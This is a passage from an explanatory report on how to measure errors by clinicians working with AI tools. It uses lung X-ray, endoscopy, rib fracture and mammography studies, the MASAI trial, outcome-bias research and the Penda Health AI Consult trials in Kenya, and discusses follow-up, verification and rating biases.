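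When the AI's output was abnormal, by contrast, the report was normal for only 53 of 503 cancers (11%). People missed a far larger share of the cancers that the AI missed, but the AI's normal output may not have been the cause. The trial had no group that worked without AI, and Woznitza and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell what the reporters would have found unaided.

### How far the trial's figures can be trusted

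The 60% is only a rough guide to the true omission error rate. Woznitza and colleagues counted a report as abnormal if it mentioned any abnormality, including an enlarged heart. So for some of the 450 cancers in the top row, neither the reporter nor the AI may have suspected cancer, which would put the number of joint misses above 33. But some tumours were probably not visible on the X-ray, and a normal report in those cases was not a mistake.

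This second problem may be substantial. Woznitza and colleagues examined cancers found after the reporter had dismissed an AI finding, and say they know of only a few cases in which the reporter had definitely made an error. They also divided the cancers into four groups only after the trial, which they had designed to test prioritisation. Better data could raise or lower the 60% considerably. The 0% from disagreements would not change, because it does not depend on what happened to the 33 patients.

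The reviewers were also fallible. They judged that 21,511 X-rays had no finding that required action, but 57 lung cancers followed. They separated high-risk from low-risk X-rays well, since lung cancer followed about 0.3% of the X-rays they cleared and 35% (232 of 672) of those on which they suspected it. Still, the 57 were 15% of all the lung cancers that followed a reviewed X-ray. If the AI had correctly flagged one of those 57 cancers and the reporter had dismissed the flag, the reviewers would have wrongly sided with the reporter.

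The X-rays for these 57 cancers are different from those for the 33, which never qualified for review. The X-rays for the 57 can come from any of the other three groups, because an AI and a reporter may both call an X-ray abnormal but disagree about a particular finding.

Two of the trial's published results should also be read with care. The abstract reports that the expert review identified actionable findings in 6,750 X-rays, but this total includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed. The reviewers' recommendations add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays they examined. The paper also gives the AI's specificity for opacities (hazy or white patches on the lung) as 40%, but Woznitza and colleagues calculated this from only the 28,261 X-rays with at least one disagreement. The other 65,065 probably included many on which the AI had correctly found no opacity, so its specificity across the whole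 trial was probably much higher.

Leaving agreements out therefore makes an AI look worse, because it drops the easy cases that the AI got right, whereas counting every agreement as correct makes the AI look better. Both methods give commission and omission error rates of zero.

### What the reviewers knew

Reviewers, like members of an expert panel, may defer to the original report if they can see it. Woznitza and colleagues do not say whether their reviewers knew the findings of the AI and the original report. In a smaller study, the reviewer knew both.

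Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, compared an AI's output with radiologists' reports on 650 scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. The two differed in some respect, such as the number, size or position of the nodules, on 546 scans (84%). One experienced chest radiologist then reviewed these scans with both in view, and sided with the original report on all but two.

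The AI may really have been that inaccurate, but a reviewer who deferred to the reports would have produced the same result, and the two can't be told apart from the study's results. The 104 scans on which the AI and the report agreed had no second review, although the reporting radiologists had seen the AI's output and could have copied its mistakes. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the output could have inflated agreement, but argue that the radiologists disagreed with the AI so often that many of them probably did not rely on it.

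Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, ran AI software on chest X-rays and CT scans that radiologists at an English hospital trust had already reported on. The software flagged 330 findings that seemed to be missing from the reports. The study hid the original radiologist's identity from the reviewers, which removed one reason for them to defer, and they confirmed 63 of the findings (19%).

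Bhatia and colleagues concluded that radiologists had missed far fewer findings than the 3% to 5% that earlier research had suggested. But the study could count only the misses that the AI detected, and the software's sensitivity was set between 50% and 65%, depending on the condition. For the four conditions studied on CT, the confirmed misses add up to about 2.0 per 100 scans. Dividing each condition's rate by the software's sensitivity for that condition raises the total to about 3.7. This correction is crude because it assumes that the AI detects the findings radiologists missed as easily as any others. If those findings are also harder for the AI, the real total is higher. The results therefore do not show that these radiologists missed fewer findings than expected.

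### When the second opinion comes from someone without the AI

Disagreements are more informative when one of the two readings is made without the AI. In *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy*, Miyazono, Umeno and colleagues (2026) studied 249 videos from cameras that patients had swallowed. Two endoscopists read every video, one with an AI that drew boxes around suspected lesions and one without it, and they swapped roles halfway through. When both recorded the same finding, the researchers counted it as correct. A third endoscopist decided the cases where they differed.

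| | Lesions |
|---|---|
| Found by both readings | 1,321 |
| Found only with AI | 211 |
| Found only without AI | 18 |
| Total | 1,550 |

The reported sensitivities are 98.8% with AI and 86.4% without. Both are probably too high, because the total leaves out any lesions that both endoscopists missed. If there were 100 such lesions, the sensitivities would fall to 93% and 81%, but their ratio would stay the same. The study is therefore better evidence that AI helped than of how many lesions are missed with or without it.

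The unaided reading gives this study an advantage over LungIMPACT because it can reveal lesions that both the AI and the endoscopist using it missed. Comparing the AI's findings with that endoscopist's cannot reveal them. When using the AI, the endoscopists watched the whole video but recorded no lesion that the AI had not already boxed. If the AI did not box some of the 18 lesions found only in the unaided reading, missing those lesions was an omission error, and the omission error rate among the AI's known misses was 100%. The AI had at most 18 known misses, partly because it drew so many boxes, about 1,470 per video, 63% of which did not match a real lesion.

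Much also depends on the third endoscopist, because he decided every case that makes up the difference between the two methods. Miyazono and colleagues do not say whether he could see the AI's boxes or knew which reading had used them.

### Checking disagreements against a better test

A confirmatory test reduces the problem of deference because its result does not depend on what the reviewer thinks of a colleague. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI on chest X-rays at an emergency department in Taipei and hid its output from the clinicians. The AI flagged rib fractures in 1,357 cases where the radiologist's report mentioned none. The researchers checked 11 of these cases against CT scans and confirmed seven fractures the radiologists had missed.

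Huang and colleagues chose the 11 cases partly because the patients had already had a CT scan and partly for their clinical interest, so seven out of 11 is not an estimate for all 1,357. The result does show that some of the AI's apparent false alarms were correct, which matters for any study that uses reports as its reference standard.

Huang and colleagues did not change the AI's scores after finding the seven fractures. They explain that altering the reference standard after a study has finished can introduce bias. Here the change could only have helped the AI, because they had checked only cases that the AI had flagged and the report had not. Nobody checked for missed fractures in the 18,972 cases where neither the AI nor the report had identified one.

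### Reviewing cases whether or not the two agree

Reviewing agreements need not take a great deal of work. For *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, Pettet, West and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample from 27,432 head scans that a British company had reported with AI support. Auditing radiologists reviewed 1,315 scans, about a twentieth of the number of X-rays reviewed in LungIMPACT. They found bleeding in or around the brain on 112, including 16 on which the AI had detected none. Because the sample included agreements, the audit could reveal bleeds that both the AI and the original radiologist had missed.

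The auditors looked at each scan first but gave their verdict only after seeing the original report and the AI's output, so either could have influenced them. Pettet and colleagues used the verdicts to score the AI and left errors in the original reports out of their analysis. Comparing those reports with the verdicts would have shown how many of the 16 bleeds the original radiologists had also missed. That would have given an omission error rate, though from only 16 cases.

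## Following people up to find missed cases

Rereading an image can only uncover problems that the image shows. Researchers can also follow the unflagged cases for a set period and count any problem that surfaces as a miss. This is how the LungIMPACT researchers learned of the 33 lung cancers for which both the AI's output and the report were normal. Follow-up covers the double negatives without testing anyone, and where a registry records every cancer diagnosed in a region, researchers can follow tens of thousands of people fairly cheaply.

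According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, about 30% of cancers in screened women are interval cancers, which are found between a negative screening and the next one. Some were absent at screening and grew quickly afterwards, some were present but invisible on a mammogram, and some were visible but overlooked. Only the overlooked ones are the radiologist's errors, but follow-up counts all three kinds as missed.

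### Different standards for different people

A study that relies on follow-up usually has differential verification, meaning that it checks different cases by different standards. In breast screening, recalled women have further tests, while the rest are only followed to see whether cancer is diagnosed later.

Follow-up is often the only ethical option. *Challenges in diagnostic accuracy studies in primary care* describes a study of a stool test for inflammatory bowel disease in children. Children at high risk had an endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The researchers thought it wrong to do this to children who were probably healthy, so they followed those children for a year instead.

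Follow-up and testing miss different cases. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for lung clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Of these, 57 had angiography, and the researchers counted the other 74 as free of clots if none came to light later. A small clot that dissolved by itself would show up on angiography but not in follow-up. But follow-up can reveal disease that a test would miss. A child with mild bowel disease might have a normal endoscopy on the first day and obvious symptoms six months later.

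Pavlou and colleagues warn that using a better standard for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. This happens when the weaker standard misses disease, because the missed cases are then counted as correct negatives. But *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* notes that the bias can go in either direction. Follow-up can make sensitivity look too low, because disease that develops during the wait is counted as a miss.

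The tests on flagged cases can be wrong too. The Dutch study *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* looked at women who were recalled by radiologists, cleared by the hospital, and then found to have cancer at the next screening. Two radiologists checked whether both recalls concerned the same spot. If so, the first recall had been right and the hospital had been wrong to clear the woman. Without this check, a study would record the first recall as a false alarm, or as a commission error if an AI had flagged the spot.

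### How long to wait

Too short a follow-up period misses slow cancers that were overlooked at screening, while too long a period also counts many that began afterward. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) gives yearly figures for Britain's National Health Service, which screened women every three years and found 60.4 cancers per 10,000 screenings. The last column of the table shows the cancers found at screening as a share of all the cancers known at that point.

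| Follow-up | Interval cancers so far, per 10,000 | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.5 | 92% |
| 2 years | 16.8 | 78% |
| 3 years | 29.0 | 68% |

The mammograms and the radiologists' decisions are the same in every row. A programme that screens every year will therefore tend to look more sensitive than one that screens every three years, even if its radiologists are no better.

Longer follow-up does not necessarily make the estimate of missed cases more accurate. In a Dutch study that Houssami and Hunter summarise, two radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 800 interval cancers. They judged that 31% of the cancers diagnosed in the first year had been missed at screening, compared with 19% of those diagnosed in the second.

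The omission error rate is especially sensitive to the choice of follow-up period because it depends on so few cases. In the invented cohort of 10,000 from the earlier sections, the AI missed 20 problems, of which the person caught 8 and missed 12. Suppose the problem is cancer, some of the 12 are found late or never, and new cancers appear among the other double negatives.

| Follow-up | Overlooked cancers that have surfaced | New cancers | Recorded omission error rate |
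|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 1 | 5 ÷ 13 = 38% |
| 2 years | 8 | 6 | 14 ÷ 22 = 64% |
| 3 years | 9 | 15 | 24 ÷ 32 = 75% |

The two-year figure is close to the true 60% only because two errors nearly cancel out. It includes six cancers that were not yet present and leaves out four that were already present.

Studies also differ in whether they include in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began, and women who skipped their next appointment. Partly for these reasons, and partly because cancer is more common in some populations, reported rates of interval cancer range from 7.0 to 49.3 per 10,000 screenings. Houssami and Hunter therefore recommend using the rates to monitor one programme over time, not to compare programmes. The length of follow-up can also vary within a study. LungIMPACT followed everyone to the same date, so some patients had nearly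 two years of follow-up and others about six months.

### Going back to the earlier image

Once radiologists know where a cancer was, they can look again at the screening mammogram to separate overlooked cancers from those that nobody could have seen. Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* for 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian programme that used tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Three radiologists sorted the cancers by what was visible at screening. The researchers also ran an AI on the images and noted whether its strongest mark was where the cancer was.

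| Visible at screening | Interval cancers | Marked by the AI | Not marked by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious finding | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Subtle finding | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Non-specific finding | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Nothing | 19 | 1 | 18 |
| Total | 46 | 16 | 30 |

The radiologists who first read these mammograms had no AI. If they had used this AI and made the same decisions, they would have made 30 omission errors if every interval cancer counts as a miss, or three if only the obvious findings count. Of the 19 cancers with nothing visible at screening, 17 were found more than a year later, which suggests that many were new or had grown quickly.

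The method's weakness is that the reviewers know there was a cancer. A faint shadow looks more significant to someone who knows a tumour grew there. Houssami and Hunter describe a pilot study that mixed the mammograms of interval cancers into radiologists' daily work. Reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers judged some of them suspicious more often than the radiologists who didn't know. An informed review will therefore tend to count too many misses.

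Reviewers can reduce this bias by reading the screening image before they see the later one that shows the tumour. They can also mix in images from healthy women. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* included 90 normal mammograms so that the radiologists would not assume there was always something to find.

Hiding the outcome creates a different problem, because radiologists who are looking hard for cancer mark many harmless findings. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024), five radiologists read 239 earlier screening examinations without knowing the outcomes. At least two of the five marked the site of the later cancer in 39 of the 91 examinations that preceded a cancer found at the next screening (43%). But at least two also marked something in 43 of the 90 examinations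 from women who remained free of cancer (48%). The comparison is a little unfair, since a mark anywhere counted for the healthy women, and the lowest mark meant only "probably benign". Still, such marks are poor evidence that a radiologist should have recalled the woman. When the five discussed the images together, knowing the outcomes, they classified only 17 of the 91 as misses.

Opinions recorded at the time of screening are free of hindsight. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, compared reviewers' later verdicts on 1,007 interval cancers with the scores that two radiologists had originally given each mammogram. The odds that reviewers called a cancer missed were 3.0 times as high if one of the two radiologists had found the mammogram suspicious, and 6.3 times as high if both had. If the reviewers did not know the original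 scores, this is good evidence that their verdicts reflect something visible in the images. But most of the mammograms had not looked suspicious to either radiologist.

### People who disappear from follow-up

Follow-up works only if researchers learn of a diagnosis. People move away, die of something else or go to another hospital, and registries can take months to record a cancer. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, a study of needle tests for breast cancer, relied on follow-up imaging for patients whose first tests were negative, but lost track of 191 people.

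If researchers assume that anyone they have not heard from is healthy, they overestimate sensitivity and underestimate the omission error rate. The clinic has records of the cancers it found, so the cancers this assumption leaves out are mostly those it overlooked.

Some studies assume that unchecked people are healthy without following them up. *Accuracy of colposcopy to triage HPV-positive women in cervical cancer screening* reviewed 11 studies of colposcopy, in which a doctor examines the cervix under magnification. In two of them, women whose cervix looked normal had neither a biopsy nor another visit, and in another study only some did. The reviewers counted the unchecked women as healthy, but rated all three studies at high risk of bias because the doctor's impression had helped determine the diagnosis it was scored against.

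### The MASAI trial

The largest test of AI in this section is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomised 105,934 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. In the control arm, radiologists used standard double reading without AI. In the other arm, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more.

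Gommers and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening as interval cancers. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from an earlier paper on the same trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
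| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (rate × women) | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The published sensitivities follow from these counts. With AI, sensitivity is 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%. Without AI, it is 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%.

The researchers designed the trial to test whether AI would increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate in the AI arm was 0.88 times the rate in the control arm (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so they could rule out an increase of that size but could not show that AI reduced interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval for the difference equivalent to between about 37 fewer and 15 more interval cancers in an arm of this size. Better detection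 can have a much clearer effect on interval cancers, as in the Dutch trial DENSE, where inviting women to have an MRI scan as well as a mammogram halved the rate.

Specificity hardly depends on follow-up. Among more than 52,000 healthy women in each arm, there were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without, so a few dozen undiscovered cancers would not visibly change the specificity.

Incomplete records would affect sensitivity more. In the first report on the trial, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues linked the women to a regional cancer registry. The registry was slow to record new cases, so they also checked the patient records of every woman whom radiologists had recalled. For interval cancers, they planned to wait six months after the two-year follow-up for the registry to catch up. If the registry had still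 missed a tenth of the interval cancers in each arm, the true sensitivities would be about 79% and 72%, and the gap between the arms would barely change.

These sensitivities describe each arm as a whole, so to calculate an omission error rate, researchers would need to split the 338 detected cancers and the 82 interval cancers according to whether the software had flagged them. The software also rated 655 women's mammograms as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of these women, despite instructions to recall them all unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Researchers would need to follow up the other 400 or so women to find out which of these decisions were wrong rejections of the software's advice.

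### The 65 extra cancers

The AI arm found 76 more cancers at screening than the control arm. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the AI arm should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, the AI arm recorded 420 and the control arm 355, a difference of 65.

Randomisation should have given the two arms nearly the same number of cancers. If each had 420 detectable cancers, the 262 found in the control arm give a sensitivity of 62%, not the published 74%. The published figure is higher because a missed cancer counts only if it surfaces within the follow-up period.

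The in situ cancers show the problem most clearly, because they seldom cause symptoms. Screening found 68 of them in the AI arm and 45 in the control arm. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the interval cancer totals leaves only 7 in situ interval cancers in the AI arm and 4 in the control arm. The AI arm therefore had a lower measured sensitivity for in situ cancer, 90.7% (68 ÷ 75) against 91.8% (45 ÷ 49), even though it found about 50% more of these cancers at screening. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports the same percentages, but its headline gets the main result backwards.

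Chance could explain part of the excess, because the arms may have started with somewhat different numbers of cancers. It is unlikely to explain all of it, since a rough 95% confidence interval for the 65 extra cancers is about 10 to 120.

Another explanation is that many of the extra cancers were growing slowly and would have been found at the next screening. The Norwegian review of 239 examinations supports this, since 17 of the 18 cancers that its radiologists finally classified as missed were found at the next screening and only one was an interval cancer. The women in MASAI also had different lengths of time to develop symptoms between screenings, because the Swedish programme screens women under 55 every 18 months and older women every two years.

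The third possibility is overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms during the woman's life. Stephen Duffy, a professor of cancer screening, raised this concern about MASAI's early results in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to interim safety analysis of randomised trial on AI-supported mammography*. He said he would worry less if the cancers in the two arms proved similar in grade and type.

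Hernström and colleagues later published those details, and they are moderately reassuring. None of the 21 extra in situ cancers in the milk ducts were low-grade, the kind most likely to be harmless, and 12 were high-grade. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade 1 cancers, which usually grow slowly. These made up 37% of the invasive cancers found with AI and 31% of those found without it.

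*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This is weak evidence, since slow or harmless cancers would look the same. A fall in large tumours would be more convincing. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, there were 82 tumours larger than 20 millimetres with AI and 96 without, but chance could easily have produced this difference.

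The explanation matters a good deal for how much the AI seems to help:

| If the 65 extra cancers were | Sensitivity with AI | Sensitivity without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply counted, as in the published figures | 80.5% | 73.8% | 6.7 points |
| Slow cancers, with 65 more like them still hidden in the control arm | 80.5% | 62.4% | 18.1 points |
| Harmless, and so not counted | 76.9% | 73.8% | 3.1 points |

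The true figures could lie between these, because the 65 are probably a mixture. Screening in both arms may also have missed slow cancers that follow-up has not yet revealed, which would make both sensitivities even lower.

### Scoring decisions about harmless cancers

Overdiagnosis also distorts the scoring of individual decisions, because a radiologist is scored as right whether or not she recalls a woman with a harmless cancer. Suppose an AI flags 100 such cancers and the radiologist recalls 60 of the women. Biopsies show cancer in all 60, so she appears to have followed 60 correct flags. The other 40 women never fall ill, so she also appears to have dismissed 40 wrong flags.

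Judging all the women by the same standard would expose errors, but which errors depends on the standard. If all 100 women had a biopsy, the 40 dismissals would count as wrong rejections. If researchers could identify the cancers that would never cause harm and count those women as healthy, the 60 recalls would count as commission errors. Researchers therefore have to say whether the AI is supposed to find every cancer or only those that would cause harm. A biopsy is a good standard for the first purpose. The second would require very long follow-up without treatment, which is rarely acceptable once doctors know a cancer is there.

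### What the next screening rounds could settle

Lång, who leads the MASAI team, told Allegretto that the researchers plan to study the next screening round. If the AI arm's extra cancers were mostly slow-growing ones found early, the control arm should catch up by having about 65 more cancers than the AI arm over the following rounds. If it never catches up, overdiagnosis or an initial imbalance between the arms becomes more likely.

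This test works best if radiologists screen both groups in the same way and without AI. If they start using AI for everyone, they may find harmless cancers in the control group that they would have missed without it. The totals would then converge even if all the extra cancers had been harmless.

The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening, and running the AI on the control arm's old mammograms. If the AI gives high scores to many women in the control arm whose cancers were found only at the next round, that would be strong evidence that slow cancers were already there and detectable. It would not show how many of those cancers would ever have made the women ill.

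## Judging the decision or judging what happened next

Researchers can learn from follow-up what happened to a patient, but the result does not always show whether the decision was good. A patient can die of a rare complication even though the doctor weighed the evidence well, or recover from a cold after being prescribed the wrong medicine. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to score a decision by its result or by its quality, given what the person knew at the time.

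The two scores can differ enormously. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients, most of whom would recover without help.

| Treatment | Patients | Got worse | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| Wrong | 300 | 12 | 288 |

A researcher who counts an error whenever a patient gets worse will record 19 errors, although 300 patients had the wrong treatment. Seven of the 19 patients who got worse had the right treatment, and 288 patients who had the wrong one count as successes.

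This problem is smaller when follow-up reveals a fact about the case, such as a tumour already present at screening, and much larger when the result depends on luck or on how the illness would have developed anyway. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, argues that outcomes measure the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has good incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities.

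### How knowing the result affects raters

Researchers can instead ask experts to judge the decision itself. But experts who know how a case ended tend to judge it differently.

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the risk in both versions, so they learned nothing new about the decision from the result.

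That experiment had only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and each person saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Even the 44 people who said that results should not count gave higher ratings after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96).

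Baron and Hershey distinguish this outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which knowing the result makes people think it was more likely all along. In Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, and those told that the British had won gave them 57%. People who knew the result still overestimated its likelihood when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones.

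Doctors are also susceptible to outcome bias. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

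Some of that fall may not be bias. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can be fair evidence of a bad decision when the rater doesn't know everything the decision maker knew. A permanent injury might suggest that the anaesthetist reacted slowly, even if the case summary doesn't mention a delay. But a study that counted errors from these ratings would still record more of them among badly injured patients, even though their care was no different on paper.

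Reviewers can be much more likely to classify an interval cancer as missed when they know the outcome. In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists, each reviewing alone, classified 46 of 231 interval cancers (20%) as missed when they did not know the outcomes and 83 (36%) when they did.

### One tool scored both ways

Two studies of the same AI tool in Kenya show how much the scoring method can matter. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult into its patient record system. The tool used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check what the clinician typed during a visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Most of the clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree.

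In the earlier study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse, Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had 108 physicians rate the notes of 5,666 visits. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. Penda also phoned patients after eight days to ask how they felt.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool also rated the notes from 2,000 visits.

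| | With AI Consult | Without | Comparison (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors in notes, 2025 | 29% | 35% | 16% fewer (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment errors in notes, 2025 | 50% | 57% | 13% fewer (7% to 18%) |
| Not feeling better after eight days, 2025 | 3.8% | 4.3% | No significant difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days, 2026 | 2.2% | 2.0% | Adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |

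The error percentages in the first two rows are approximations calculated from the published reductions. In the trial, the odds of a better rating for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool as without it (1.25 to 2.34), and the result for diagnosis was similar.

The raw failure rate was slightly lower without the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower with it. The adjustment allows for differences between clinical officers and between clinics, which were unevenly split between the arms. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI arm and 9% of the others. After adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore shows no clear effect in either direction.

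### How the trial found its failures

Research assistants called patients on days 3 and 14. If a patient reported a problem, two family physicians independently read a summary of the case and decided whether it was a treatment failure. They could not see which arm the patient was in or what the tool had advised. If they could not agree, a third physician decided.

A failure could be an outcome, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to more specialised care, or a death. It could also be a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription, which are judgments about the decision. The trial's main measure therefore mixes outcomes with judgments about decisions. It counts a bad prescription only if the patient reported a problem, and the physicians who judged the prescription knew that something had gone wrong. Outcome bias could have raised the number of failures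 in both arms, though probably by similar amounts because the physicians did not know which arm they were judging.

### Better decisions or better notes

The raters in both studies judged the clinicians' notes, not the visits themselves. AI Consult read the same notes and prompted clinicians to fill gaps. By the end of the 2025 study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest fall in errors, 32%, was in history-taking, which raters can judge only from what the clinician wrote down. In the trial, clinicians could also copy the tool's suggestions into the record. A rater who knows nothing about the tool can still prefer a fuller note, so blinding does not remove this bias.

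Better notes alone could produce a difference as large as the one in the 2025 study. Suppose 30% of treatments in each group are wrong and raters recognise all of them. Suppose raters also mark down 38% of the correct treatments without the tool, and 28% with it, because the notes do not explain them.

- Recorded error rate without the tool = 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.38) = 57%
- Recorded error rate with the tool = 0.30 + (0.70 × 0.28) = 50%

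These are the rates that physicians recorded in the 2025 study, but in this example the tool has not changed a single treatment.

Some evidence suggests that treatment did change. Korom and colleagues' raters found fewer inappropriate medicines with the tool, a judgement that depends partly on the prescription itself. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. More direct checks found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, clinicians correctly gave or withheld antibiotics in 42% of cases with the tool and 46% without it, but there were only 315 such patients.

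Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models rate the notes. Their ratings showed a 19% to 22% fall in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers suggest that the larger fall may be an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people start working towards it. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one AI model, so another model might rate those notes highly even if the care was no better.

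Better notes therefore probably explain some of the measured improvement, but the two studies do not show how much. Recordings of the visits would let raters judge what the clinician asked and did without relying on the clinician's notes.

### Why better decisions might not change the results

The trial might not have detected a benefit even if clinicians did make better decisions. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care clear up by themselves. About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in roughly half of the visits, but only about 4% of the patients reached by phone said they were not feeling better. Either the raters were too strict or most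 of the errors did no harm that patients noticed within eight days.

Patients' later behaviour can make poor decisions look good. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines went elsewhere for care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers think patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A clinic that treated these visits as a sign of error would penalise clinicians who refused unnecessary antibiotics.

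The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Suppose a tool reduces wrong treatments by 13%, from 300 to 260, in the invented clinic at the start of this section. The number of patients who get worse falls only from 19 to about 18, because some patients get worse despite the right treatment, including a few of those whose treatment the tool corrects. A trial would need roughly 400,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The confidence interval from Agweyu and colleagues' trial easily includes such a difference, so the result does not contradict the ratings of the notes.

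The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network of clinics, so some clinicians in the control arm may already have learned from the tool. During the earlier study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that they were learning to avoid the mistakes that trigger them.

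Only about 38.5% of patients in the 2025 study answered the eight-day call, which is a serious weakness. Incomplete follow-up cannot explain the trial's result, however, because the trial lost only 90 patients to follow-up. If treatment had failed in a tenth of them, that would add nine failures to the 196 recorded.

The short follow-up matters more. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% of those they assessed without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they missed other cases of high blood pressure, those patients would probably have felt no worse after 14 days, and the trial would have counted their visits as successes.

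Rare failures and quick recovery are enough to explain the trial's result, whether or not the raters scored longer notes too highly. The trial therefore cannot show whether the tool improved clinicians' decisions.

### Which error rates each method can support

A randomised trial that scores patient outcomes can show whether patients do better overall when clinicians have the tool. Health services often want to know this most, but the overall result combines the effects of good, bad and missing advice. To calculate a commission error rate, researchers also need to know which flags were wrong. If AI Consult wrongly flags a safe medicine and the clinician withdraws it, the patient will probably recover and nobody will report a problem.

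Expert ratings of individual alerts can supply that information. The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The commission error rate would be the share of those 42 that clinicians followed. With so few wrong alerts, the estimate would be imprecise. A rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35% to 65%.

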